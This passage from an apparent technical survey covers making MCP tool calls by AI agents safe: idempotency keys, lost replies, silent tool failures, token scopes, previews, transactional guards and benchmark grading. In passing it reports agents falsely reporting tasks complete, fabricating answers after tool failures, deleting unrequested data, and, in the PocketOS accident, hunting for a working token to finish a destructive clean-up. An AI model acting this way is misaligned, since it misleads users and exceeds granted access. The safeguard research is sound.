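Databases solve this with two-phase commit. Each participant first promises that it can complete its part, without making anything final. A coordinator collects the promises and then tells all the participants to complete or all of them to cancel. The airline and the hotel would both have to offer such a promise and keep it even if the agent's program crashed. An agent cannot build this promise out of ordinary booking calls, because they take effect immediately. Holds that expire are a partial substitute, but the hotel's hold may run out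 just after the agent has confirmed the flight. Some agent runtimes implement parts of this recovery, using properties that their developers have recorded for each tool.

### Why "safe to repeat" is weaker than a key

The annotation `idempotentHint`, which marks a tool as safe to repeat, suits `delete_note`, but it can't help with a tool that sends money, because two identical payments may both be intended. An idempotency key solves this. It is a string that the caller chooses for one logical operation and sends with every attempt at it:

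```
send_payment("landlord", 800)                        → no reply
send_payment("landlord", 800)                        → a retry, or another month's rent?

send_payment("landlord", 800, key="rent-2026-12")    → no reply
send_payment("landlord", 800, key="rent-2026-12")    → "Paid." (one payment in total)
```

A server that receives a key it has already used returns the original result without paying again. January's rent gets a new key, so the server pays it. If a request reuses a key with a different amount, the server should refuse it.

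A key also helps with operations that are already idempotent. Suppose an agent replaces the text of a shopping list and the reply disappears:

```
agent:   replace_note("n18", "milk")     → no reply, but the note changes
phone:   changes the text to "milk, eggs"
agent:   replace_note("n18", "milk")     → the eggs have disappeared
```

Repeating a call that writes to a note is harmless only if nobody changes the note in between. If both calls carried the same idempotency key, the server would recognise the second as a retry and leave any edits made in between intact.

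*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the idempotency key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. This requires no memory of earlier attempts, but it can cause two kinds of error. With ten-minute blocks, a payment at 12:09:50 and its retry at 12:10:10 get different keys, so the server pays twice. If the agent intends two identical payments within one block, they get the same key and the server makes only one of them. The agent's software can avoid both errors by creating one key for each intended payment and saving it before the first attempt.

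The server must store the key in the same indivisible step as the payment, because a server that pays and then crashes before storing the key will pay again on the next attempt. If a bank moves the money, the server also has to send the bank a key.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, proposes a common way to send idempotency keys over the web. MCP has no equivalent. A server's author can add a `key` argument to a tool and correctly set `idempotentHint` to true, because repeating the call with the same key has no further effect. But the host cannot tell from the hint whether the tool takes a key or which argument holds it.

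### What annotations and Tasks supply

Annotations and the Tasks extension, with which a server returns a handle for unfinished work, cover only a small part of what a caller needs:

| Anomaly | What the caller needs | What MCP supplies |
|---|---|---|
| duplicated effect | a way to mark two attempts as one operation | a hint that repeating is harmless; with Tasks, a status to check before retrying |
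| missing effect | a reliable answer about the outcome | with Tasks, a final status |
| orphaned compensation | the outcome, before any refund | with Tasks, the same status |
| residue | a way to prevent or cancel the effect | nothing |
| premature externalization | a preview, draft or hold | nothing |
| contaminated speculation | a record of which effects depend on which | nothing |
| conflicting externalization | coordination at the shared resource | nothing |
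| phantom compensation | control over who sees an effect early | nothing |

Trofimov and Novikov conclude that annotations cannot fully express any of the eight capabilities. They say Tasks provides part of the information needed to guard against duplicated and missing effects. A final status should also help before a refund, but the caller still has to read the result inside it.

A client can also lose track of a task if the server's first reply is lost, because that reply contains the task identifier. The July 2026 redesign removed the request that listed a client's tasks, so the client cannot recover the identifier that way and does not know whether its original request took effect. If the client chose the identifier before sending the request, it would still have it after the reply was lost.

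A server's developer can fill most of these gaps with extra tools, such as `quote_flight`, `hold_flight` and `get_payment_status`. Each server will probably do this differently, so the model has to infer from the descriptions how to use the tools together.

### What agents do after a timeout

Li also measured how agents behave when replies go missing. The experiments used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and covered 25,930 runs. The test program caused faults deliberately and recorded every effect in a ledger that the agents could not see. Each task normally ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. These are the shares of runs in which an agent duplicated an action:

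| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| it took effect, but the reply disappeared | a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| it took effect, but the server reported an error | an error | 8% | 47% |
| it was still on its way | a timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| the network delivered it twice | success | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models handled an ordinary lost reply almost perfectly because they checked whether the request had taken effect before trying again. The same check failed when the request was still on its way, as the proof predicts. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed request caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them had allowed time for the service's list to update, but they counted from the error instead of from the unknown moment when the request would take effect. When the network delivered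 a request twice, the agent saw no error, so only a key sent with the original request could have prevented the duplicate.

Giving agents a way to check whether an action had gone through could even lead to more duplicates. The stronger models duplicated about 30% of actions on services that offered a lookup but did not accept keys, compared with only 13% on services with no lookup. Without a lookup, the agents usually asked a person.

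Li then changed the services so that every write accepted a key. Agents attached one in 98% of runs without further prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When agents retried delayed requests with the original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to it. The host's software could prevent both mistakes by choosing the key and reusing it for every retry.

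When delays varied unpredictably between 40 seconds and two hours, a rule to wait an hour before checking got every action right in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. Keys attached by a program achieved 94% in a minute and a half. Automatic retries, which many software libraries perform without reporting them to the model, reduced the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the write before the model could check.

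The services were simulated and nearly every run contained a fault, so the percentages don't show how often agents pay twice in ordinary use. But the comparison between services with and without keys is fair, because the models, tasks and faults were the same for both. The comparison suggests that a standard key argument in MCP would prevent more duplicates than a better model would. Li recommends adding this argument, along with a status check for every write and documented limits on delays.

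A key alone doesn't let a caller find out whether an action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software at chosen points and compared several versions. Simple versions repeated an effect in 117 of 200 cases, while a version with keys, a durable log and a recovery step repeated none. Xu then removed the recovery step, in which the software checks the target system after a crash to see what it has done. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the effect, the software could not establish whether the action had happened. A key resolves such a case only if the software sends the call again and the server returns the original result.

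### Tools that report success when they failed

A timeout at least shows the caller that something is uncertain, while a false report of success gives no warning. Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. Tools also return false reports of success.

In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) provoked 21 harmless failures on ten public MCP servers, for example by calling tools that did not exist. Three of the replies were formatted as successes, with the failure described only in their text. None of the 21 replies included information on whether it was safe to repeat the call, and MCP has no standard field for this in a tool's result. The sample is small and, for safety, excludes timeouts and half-completed writes, where this information would matter most.

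The false report may also come from a service behind the MCP server. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to commercial web services from 27 companies. One search for vice presidents at firms with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the range was written as "51,200", the format the service expected. When it was written as "51-200", the service ignored the limit, reported success and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit.

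When a service listed its accepted values in a form that software could check, all 111 wrong requests returned an explicit error. When only a sentence in the documentation described those values, 44 of 61 wrong requests failed silently. Agents noticed 12% of the silent failures and repaired none. In one test, listing the accepted values in the tool's input schema reduced failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. MCP servers can list accepted values in `inputSchema`.

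These requests only searched for data, but the same fault would be much worse in a write. Suppose a tool called `delete_notes` takes an argument `older_than`, and the server ignores values it can't interpret. If an agent sent "1 year" instead of "365d", the server would delete every note and report success. For a destructive tool, the server should reject any argument it can't interpret.

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed undisclosed failures from tests of 15 scientific tools. The researchers traced 52 to the underlying web services and 25 to the code that connects those services to agents. Most of the 91 involved missing data or faulty searches, and only four concerned error handling or false reports of success. The tools mainly read data, and the researchers tested them where they already suspected a fault, so the figures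 show where such failures arise but not how common they are.

Models could in principle catch false reports by checking the result. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered single tool replies sent over MCP and found that the five agent set-ups it tested handled bad data without an error message worse than they handled crashes. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents ended 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool by confidently giving a made-up answer. They usually accepted the faulty data the first time they saw it, before any retry.

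Of the 1,000 payments, 10 are on the agent's list to investigate. If one in 200 of the other 990 replies wrongly reported success, about five more invoices would be unpaid, and nobody would have a reason to look for them until the suppliers complained.

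## Limiting the damage and undoing it

Suppose a support agent uses an MCP server with a tool called `delete_customer`, which erases the first customer it finds with a given name and sends an email confirming the deletion. Two customers are named Meyer, and the agent deletes the wrong one. Every message is valid, the reply arrives, and a hurried employee has approved the call. How much the company loses now depends on how it limited the tool beforehand and which copies of the data survive.

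### Leaving out tools the agent doesn't need

An agent that only answers questions about orders doesn't need `delete_customer`. Davies (2026), in *Expose Only the MCP Tools You Choose*, gives the example of the payments company Stripe, whose MCP server offers `create_refund` alongside `fetch_stripe_resources`. An agent meant only to look up customers can therefore also issue refunds. Many hosts let users switch off individual tools, but a company would have to do this in every host. With a gateway, a program through which it routes its MCP traffic, the company can switch them off in one place. Davies writes for Zuplo, which sells such gateways.

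The gateway from the software company MuleSoft removes a blocked tool from the list sent to the client and rejects any call to it. Removing the tool usually keeps the model from trying it, but the rejection is still necessary because the model could find the tool's name elsewhere, such as in planted text.

The documentation for WSO2's gateway shows two opposite configurations. One allows every tool except `delete-all` and `drop-database`, and the other blocks every tool except `list-files` and `read-file`. If the server's developer adds a tool called `purge_archive`, the first configuration allows it, while the second blocks it until somebody reviews it. Blocking by default is safer for a server the company doesn't control, but users also have to wait for useful new tools.

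Rules based on tool names can't separate a harmless `run_sql` call from a destructive one, and they stay the same when a developer changes what a tool does. A gateway that reads the arguments could reject refunds above 100 euros, but somebody has to write such rules for each tool. The gateway also controls only the traffic that passes through it, so it would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which didn't go through MCP.

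### What a token allows

A narrow credential limits a call whichever route it takes. For remote servers, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client obtains a token with a limited scope, meaning a named set of permissions. If the customer server has the scopes `customers:read` and `customers:delete`, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, points the client to an authorisation server and asks for `customers:read`.
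2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. Its request names the MCP server in a field called `resource`.
3. The user logs in and agrees, and the client receives a token.
4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server must check that the authorisation server issued it for this particular server.

If the agent later calls `delete_customer`, the server should return the error `insufficient_scope` and name the missing scope, `customers:delete`. The client can then ask the user for a wider token. This puts a useful stop between reading and deleting, but it may happen only once, because the client is supposed to request the new scope together with those it already has. The agent can then make further deletions with the same token. Developers also decide how finely to divide the scopes, so one such as `files:write` could cover both creating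 a file and erasing one.

The check in step 4 prevents a token for one server from working on another. A weather server that kept the user's token could not use it to delete customer records. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token to a service behind it, and requires a separate token for that service. According to the Model Context Protocol security guide, passing the token on can make the service's logs misleading, because requests may appear to come from somebody other than the MCP server.

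The separate credential that the customer server uses for its database needs limits too. If the server connects as an administrator, only its own code keeps a user with `customers:read` from deleting records. A read-only database account would prevent changes and deletions even if that code had a bug. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and local servers that communicate through standard input and output are supposed to take their credentials from the user's environment instead. Those credentials may allow far more than the task needs.

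A valid token doesn't make an action appropriate. The Agentic AI Foundation distinguishes the authorisation server, which establishes who somebody is and what permissions they have, from the MCP server, which decides whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call. A request to delete the wrong Meyer can pass both servers' checks. The employee is allowed to delete customers, the token is valid for this server, and company policy allows customers to be deleted, but the token doesn't record which Meyer the employee meant.

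Test and live systems should have different credentials as well as different addresses. If Bruno Lemos's test password had not worked on the live database, the clean-up that emptied the users table would have failed with a login error. This protection requires a second database, and it fails if the agent can read a file containing the live password.

### Previews and limits

A preview, or dry run, shows what a call would do without executing it. The server's developer has to build the preview, because a host cannot determine what `delete_customer` would erase.

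A separate `preview_delete_customer` tool is safer than a `dry_run` argument on the real one, because a server that ignored the argument would delete the customer when asked only for a preview. A separate tool can also use a read-only database account. With either design, the preview may be out of date by the time the customer is deleted, so it should return a version number that the server checks before deleting.

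Limits help when a call affects far more than anybody expected. A server can start a database transaction, run the deletion, count the rows and cancel everything if there are too many:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01';   -- 8,412 rows
ROLLBACK;                                                -- the limit is 10
```

The customers are still in the database after the `ROLLBACK`. A limit on each call is not enough, because an agent that makes 60 calls can delete 600 customers at 10 per call. The server should also limit the total per day, and the same applies to payments. Neither limit prevents an agent from deleting the wrong customer named Meyer, because that deletes only one row.

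### Running reads early and holding writes

An agent's software can also hold each write until a second model has reviewed it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, published in October, built such a system, SpecAgent, mainly to make agents faster and cheaper. A small model drafts several steps. Its reads run immediately, but SpecAgent holds the first action that would change something. A large model then reviews the draft, keeps the steps before the first mistake and replaces the mistaken one:

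```
small model:   find_customer("Meyer")      → runs: c42 and c57
small model:   list_orders("c57")          → runs
small model:   delete_customer("c57")      → held
large model:   accepts two steps; replaces the third with delete_customer("c42")
```

SpecAgent accepts a draft of six or eight steps without review if every step is a read. When the large model replaces a draft, the replacement runs without a second review.

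The researchers used Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters. They tested them on simulated customer service (τ²-Bench), business workflows (AutomationBench) and food delivery (VitaBench):

| Tasks | Small model alone | SpecAgent | Large model alone | SpecAgent's time, relative to large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 80.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 54% |
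| AutomationBench | 6.8% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 57% |
| VitaBench | 34.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 69% |

The researchers estimate that the time savings required 30% to 87% more computation, because the large model has to read so much text. On 101 tasks with real MCP servers, SpecAgent closed 53% to 75% of the quality gap between the small model and three large ones. It reduced the bill for the large models by 19% to 41% but saved little or no time.

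These are rates of task success, so they don't show how many harmful writes the review stopped. The protection also depends on classifying tools correctly, because the guarantee covers only actions classified as state-changing. Wang and colleagues classified tools using each benchmark's documentation and labels and the tools' observed effects. If someone had misclassified `delete_customer` as a read, it would have run before the review. On τ²-Bench and VitaBench, SpecAgent also sent replies to customers without review, although a sent reply can't be taken back. In the retail tasks, holding replies for review more than tripled calls to the large model and lowered the success rate.

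In the same paper, Wang and colleagues adapted the released code of an earlier system, Speculative Actions, which guesses a customer's next message and starts acting on the guess. That code ran tool calls in the live test environment without separating reads from writes. It succeeded on 48.5% of the retail tasks, far below the rate of the small model alone. The researchers think the unfiltered calls explain part of the drop but did not investigate further. The original Speculative Actions paper describes restrictions on such calls that the released code lacked.

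Classification would be harder for a host that connects to arbitrary MCP servers than it was for these researchers. The host would often have to rely only on the tools' annotations, which many tools lack and which may be wrong.

### Getting data back

Soft deletion hides a record and erases it only after a delay. It is usually the easiest kind of deletion to undo, because restoring the record means changing one field. Every program that reads the table must skip hidden records, or a customer whose record was deleted will keep receiving newsletters. Every deletion method must also use the delay, and before the PocketOS accident, not all of Railway's did.

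A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. If the company restores its 2 a.m. snapshot at 2 p.m., it gets Meyer's record back but loses twelve hours of everybody else's orders, unless somebody copies only that record from the snapshot. A backup should also be kept in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach, unlike the backups PocketOS lost.

Even a file restore may be incomplete. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) replayed five failed agent runs three times each and tried to undo the damage with Git. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git does not track every file, and none of the 15 attempts to continue the work succeeded. A more thorough Git clean-up removed the extra files, but 3 of the 15 attempts still failed because it didn't restore changed file permissions.

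Restoring a snapshot cannot recall the email to Meyer, because the restore changes the company's database and the email is in Meyer's mailbox on another company's computer. Meyer may already have read it and ordered from a competitor.

Restoring the agent itself can make matters worse. Some agent software regularly saves the conversation and the agent's progress, so that the agent can resume after a crash. If an outside action happens after the last save, the agent repeats it:

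```
progress saved
send_email("c42", "Your account is closed")    → sent
crash; agent restored from saved progress
send_email("c42", "Your account is closed")    → sent again
```

The restored conversation has no record of the first email, so the software could send it again. To prevent this, the software needs a separate log that a restore doesn't roll back, and ideally an idempotency key. Conversely, if the company restores the database but not the conversation, the conversation will still show the customer as deleted.

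If nobody can restore the old state, a later action, such as refunding a wrong charge, may compensate for the mistake. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation doesn't erase the original action and that the compensating call can itself have an unknown outcome.

### Atomix: waiting until the work is final

It is better not to send the email until the rest of the work is safe. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and groups related calls into a transaction. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that classifies the tool's effect:

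| Effect | When the tool runs | If the transaction fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| reversible | immediately | Atomix runs an undo action | cancelling a subscription |
| bufferable | when the transaction commits | Atomix discards the call | writing a local file |
| irreversible | when the transaction commits | Atomix discards the call | sending an email |

Suppose an agent closes Meyer's account by cancelling the subscription, writing an export file and sending an email. Atomix handles this in six steps:

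1. It opens a transaction and gives it a number that fixes its place in time. The adapters record which resources the agent reads and which it may change.
2. The subscription tool runs immediately. The file and the email wait, and the agent receives a placeholder reply for each.
3. Once all the calls have returned, the agent's software seals the transaction, so nothing more can join it.
4. Atomix waits until earlier transactions on the same resources have finished.
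5. It checks that nothing the agent read has changed since, and runs any extra check that the company has supplied.
6. If everything is in order, the transaction commits, and Atomix writes the file and sends the email. Otherwise it discards both and restores the subscription.

For step 4, Atomix keeps a marker for each resource *r*, called its frontier. The marker reaches the value *e* only when every transaction on *r* with a number below *e* has finished. A transaction *T* with the number *e*(*T*) may commit only if

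frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or may change.

If transactions 7 and 8 both involve Meyer's record, number 8 has to wait for number 7. If number 7 changed something that number 8 had read, number 8 starts again with the new data. Transactions on other customers' records don't have to wait.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran simulated retail tasks with GPT-4.1 and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of 30 tasks without leftovers or duplicates. With six other methods, it completed between 0% and 7%. Restoring saved progress and replaying the work reached 53%, too close to Atomix's result to show which is better. Even without faults, the agent completed only 60% of ten tasks, so many of the failures with Atomix probably had causes other than the failed calls.

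The difference from replaying saved work showed up in a test with emails. In 500 runs the workflow failed or lost its justification, so the email should not have gone out:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| no protection | 500 |
| compensation afterwards | 400 |
| replay from saved progress | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool misclassified | 300 |

In a matching test where the workflow succeeded, every method sent all 500 emails. Two older techniques also sent no emails by mistake, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix added 7.7 millionths of a second to each step, which is negligible next to a typical tool call. The larger drawback is that the email isn't sent until the whole transaction finishes, and the agent can't use the tool's real reply until then.

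As the table shows, the protection depends on the adapters. When adapters described the affected resources too narrowly, 66 errors from conflicting changes occurred in 200 trials. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. Without an extra check in step 5, it committed all 22 invalid transactions in one test, so it would also delete the wrong Meyer. Like any program on the caller's side, it can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. The prototype runs as a single process, and the researchers don't claim that it survives every crash without losing or repeating an action.

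### Cordon: checking the whole task

Atomix mainly controls when effects become final. Cordon also checks whether a series of individually acceptable steps adds up to something forbidden. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigates an outage, reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may reveal the secret. Cordon works as follows:

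1. It opens one transaction for the whole task, even if the task takes several turns of conversation.
2. It makes file changes and deletions in a shadow copy. The agent can see them there, but the real files stay the same.
3. It puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox without sending them.
4. It records which results the agent used to produce others, in this case from the log to the summary to the message.
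5. It checks all of this together against company policy and the permissions the user has given.
6. If the task passes, Cordon saves a list of the planned changes, applies them to the real files and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards the changes and the messages.

After a crash, Cordon uses the saved list to finish or reverse the file changes. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

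Step 5 can also enforce a limit on deletions. In one test, an agent ran a clean-up command in a folder it was allowed to change, so a program that only restricted access to folders would have permitted the command. Cordon counted the files the command had deleted in the shadow copy and, because they exceeded the limit, left the real files unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time and detected another 5 too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon addresses, so the result does not mean that Cordon would work on every dangerous task. On two sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

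When a simulated user approved every request, the average workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Undoing changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, and all 15 attempts to continue the work afterwards succeeded. But before each command, Cordon copies the agent's working folder, which takes longer for larger folders.

Chen and colleagues limit their guarantees to actions that Cordon can observe and control. Cordon can make a shadow copy of a folder on the user's computer, but not of a customer database behind somebody else's MCP server. It could hold a call to that server in the outbox, but it couldn't show in advance what the call would delete.

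### Robust Agent Compensation: undoing after a failure

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to existing agent software that lets every call take effect immediately and cleans up only if something goes wrong. RAC records each call in a log. After an error, it retries the call if the problem looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If that also fails, RAC undoes all the completed calls in reverse order and adds a report to the conversation.

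To do this, RAC needs to know which tool undoes which. A developer can specify the pairs in the agent's settings, or a server's author can add a new annotation to the tool:

```json
"annotations": { "x-compensation-tool": "restore_customer" }
```

The researchers added this annotation, which is not part of the MCP standard. If neither source names a tool, RAC uses a language model to find one.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no unwanted bookings in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent failed all three. With the stronger GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to tell whether the stronger model was worse. On a larger set of retail tasks, RAC raised the success rate from 90% to 100% and used about a third more tokens, the units of text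 that models process.

If RAC finds no tool that can undo a call, it treats the call as having had no side effects. This is sensible for a call that prints a line on a screen but wrong for one that sends an email. RAC also undoes everything, including steps that were correct and still useful. As Trofimov and Novikov note, it neither holds actions back nor uses idempotency keys, so its retries can duplicate a payment. If `delete_customer` reports success after deleting the wrong Meyer, RAC does nothing unless the developer has added a separate check for such mistakes.

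### Redesigning `delete_customer`

A safer version of the tool would take an identifier instead of a name and hide the customer for 30 days before erasing anything. The server would offer separate tools for finding, previewing and restoring customers:

```
find_customer("Meyer")              → c42 "Meyer GmbH"; c57 "Meyer & Sons"
preview_delete_customer("c42")      → 214 orders, no unpaid invoices; version 18
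delete_customer("c42", expected_version=18, key="close-c42")
                                    → approved by a person; hidden until 6 January
restore_customer("c42")             → "Restored."
```

The deletion itself is a small change to one record:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now(), version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'c42' AND version = 18 AND deleted_at IS NULL;
```

New orders and invoices must also increase the version number, or the preview could go out of date unnoticed. The server's database account can change only these two columns and has no permission to erase rows. A scheduled program with a different account erases customers whose 30 days have passed. Each change has a cost, and none is complete protection:

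| Change | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| identifier instead of a name | one extra call to look it up | the agent picks the wrong identifier |
| preview with a version check | another call; the agent has to start again if the customer has changed | the preview omits data held in other systems |
| approval, or refusal if the server can't ask | minutes or hours of waiting; unattended jobs can't use the tool | the person approves without reading |
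| one customer per call and 20 a day | a legitimate clean-up of 600 customers takes 30 days | the agent deletes 20 wrong customers |
| idempotency key | the server has to store used keys | the agent changes the key when it retries |
| hiding for 30 days | storage for hidden records; every query has to skip them | nobody notices the mistake in time |
| confirmation email held for a day | the customer waits a day for the news | somebody notices the mistake on the second day |
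| separate account for permanent erasure | another program to maintain; the agent can't erase data urgently on request | the program has a bug |
| nightly backup in another account | storage for the copies; a restore can lose a day of changes | the restore brings back customers whom the company had meant to erase |

If the company can make only one of these changes, the 30-day delay is probably the best choice, because it helps whether the model, the employee or an attacker caused the unwanted deletion. It also costs little, since with 1,000 deletions a month and 2 MB per customer, the hidden records take up about 2 GB.

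## What benchmarks test and what they leave out

A company that has made `delete_customer` safer still has to choose a model to call it, and will probably look at benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Even when two benchmarks use the same MCP servers, one can count a run as a success and the other as a failure, because one scores the agent's answer and the other scores the changes the agent made.

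### Three ways to grade a run

Suppose the user of the notes server asks an agent to add bread to the April shopping list and report how many items are on it. The agent does so, but it also tidies up:

```
list_notes()                               → n17 "Shopping, March"; n18 "Shopping, April"
read_note("n18")                           → "milk, eggs"
replace_note("n18", "milk, eggs, bread")   → "Saved."
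delete_note("n17")                         → "Deleted note n17."
answer to the user                         → "The April list now has three items."
```

A test program can grade this run by the final answer, by the final state of the notes, or by the calls the agent made on the way. In the following code, `before` and `after` are copies of all the notes at the start and end of the run:

```python
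# Final answer
answer_ok = "three" in answer

# Final state: the requested change
change_ok = after["n18"] == "milk, eggs, bread"

# Final state: the requested change and nothing else
state_ok = after == {**before, "n18": "milk, eggs, bread"}

# Every action: no deletions, because the user asked for none
actions_ok = all(call.tool != "delete_note" for call in calls)
```

`answer_ok` and `change_ok` are true even though the March list was deleted, while `state_ok` and `actions_ok` are false. A final-state check therefore catches an unrelated deletion only if it also compares the notes that should not have changed.

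Grading only the answer can also pass an agent that did too little. An agent that replied "three items" without saving anything would pass `answer_ok` but fail either check of the final state.

Comparing the whole state is complicated because a correct write may also update a timestamp or add a log entry. The check therefore has to ignore some fields, and it will miss any unwanted change in them. There may also be several correct results, such as a list with bread at the top. τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test used for SpecAgent, compares whole states in a simulated shop and airline. It checks the database at the end of a conversation against the one that correct handling would have produced.

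Some effects leave no trace in the final state. The agent could email the March list to a stranger, or delete it and then restore it from a bin. Only a record of actions shows these. A check of that record should forbid particular effects, because requiring a particular sequence of calls would fail an agent that found a shorter route. When a tool is as general as `run_sql`, the check also needs more than the tool's name. Li's hidden ledger of effects is one solution.

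### MCP-Atlas and the final answer

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) grades the agent's final answer. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks and uses 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. For each task, the agent receives one request in ordinary language and 10 to 25 tools. Three to seven are necessary, and the rest include plausible distractors. Most tasks take three to six tool calls across more than one server.

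In one example, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of the company's most engaging campaign. The correct answer consists of five claims, one of which is that three campaigns tie for first place. A language model acts as judge and gives each claim 1 point if the answer contains it, 0.5 if the answer covers part of it and 0 otherwise. The coverage of a task with *m* claims is

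coverage = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*,

where *s*ᵢ is the score of claim *i*. The agent passes if coverage is at least 75%. With four claims, it can pass with one of them entirely missing, since 3/4 = 75%.

That tolerance is reasonable for scoring a research question, but not for scoring damage. If a task checked three claims about the answer and a fourth that the agent had made no unwanted deletions, an agent could delete a database and still pass. An unwanted deletion has to fail the run regardless of the other scores.

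The judge is also imperfect. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Bandi and colleagues compared it with three people on 100 tasks, and its verdicts matched the majority's 78% of the time. The May version used three judge models, and the pass rates they gave the same agent differed by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. Other benchmarks have similar problems. Afsar cites an audit by Bhat and colleagues of four families of tool-calling benchmarks, in which automatic graders and people disagreed in 18.5% of cases.

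The best score in the February version was 62.3%, by Claude Opus 4.5. In the May results it was 82.2%, by Meta's Muse Spark. Part of this rise came from changes to the test. Scale AI, the data company where the researchers work, upgraded the judge in April, added retries after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. It then scored the models again:

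| Model | February version | After the changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 |
| o3 Pro | 43.6% | 44.5% | +0.9 |

So 7.5 of the 19.9 points between the two best scores appeared without a new model, although some of the models' settings may also have changed. Scores have kept rising. The current leaderboard has Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. The margins of error are about two points, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

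None of these scores measures how safely a model writes data. The February version lists its read-only tasks as a limitation. Bandi and colleagues left out tasks that create records, send messages or modify files because the servers connect to live services whose data they wanted to preserve. They planned to cover such tasks later in synthetic environments. The limitations listed in the May version cover judges, English-only prompts and changing services, but no longer include the lack of write tasks. Scoring still depends only on the final answer, so a model could make an unwanted write and still pass. The May version does warn against treating the benchmark as certification that an agent is safe for high-stakes use.

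The tasks are read-only, but some of the tools can write. For instance, 93 tasks require a server that executes code, and 78 require one that runs commands. The servers run in containers where most of the file system is read-only but some working folders are writable. An agent could delete a file in one of those folders and still pass by giving the right answer.

The test program restarts the containers between tasks, so every task starts from the same condition and the results are comparable. But restarting also erases any damage before anybody has counted it, and it removes a difficulty that deployed agents face. A company doesn't reset its customer database each evening, so a record that an agent wrongly changes on Monday can mislead the agent on Thursday.

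In the February version, models failed mostly by doing too little. On average, 36.0% of a model's failures came from calling no tools, and another 25.8% from completing only part of the task. In the advertising example, one model looked for the campaign data in the wrong store and gave up, although it also had access to the right one. Bandi and colleagues concluded that models mainly lacked persistence and awareness of their tools.

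Persisting after an error carries little risk when a task involves only reading. In the PocketOS accident, the agent also persisted after an error, searching until it found a token that worked. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores on a read-only benchmark rewards persistence without penalising this kind of overreach. MCP-Atlas scores can't show whether higher-scoring models overreach more often.

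### MCPMark and the final state

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) grades what the agent leaves behind. Its 127 tasks involve creating, reading, updating and deleting data through five MCP servers: 30 with files, 28 with the note-taking service Notion, 25 with a web browser, 23 with GitHub and 21 with a PostgreSQL database. The PostgreSQL server runs in a mode that permits any SQL command, including deletions.

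Each run has four steps:

1. The test program loads one of 38 prepared starting states, such as a folder that resembles an ordinary user's or a code repository with a realistic history.
2. The agent calls tools until it gives an answer without a further call. It has at most 100 turns and one hour.
3. A checking script examines the final state and decides whether the agent passes.
4. The test program restores the starting state.

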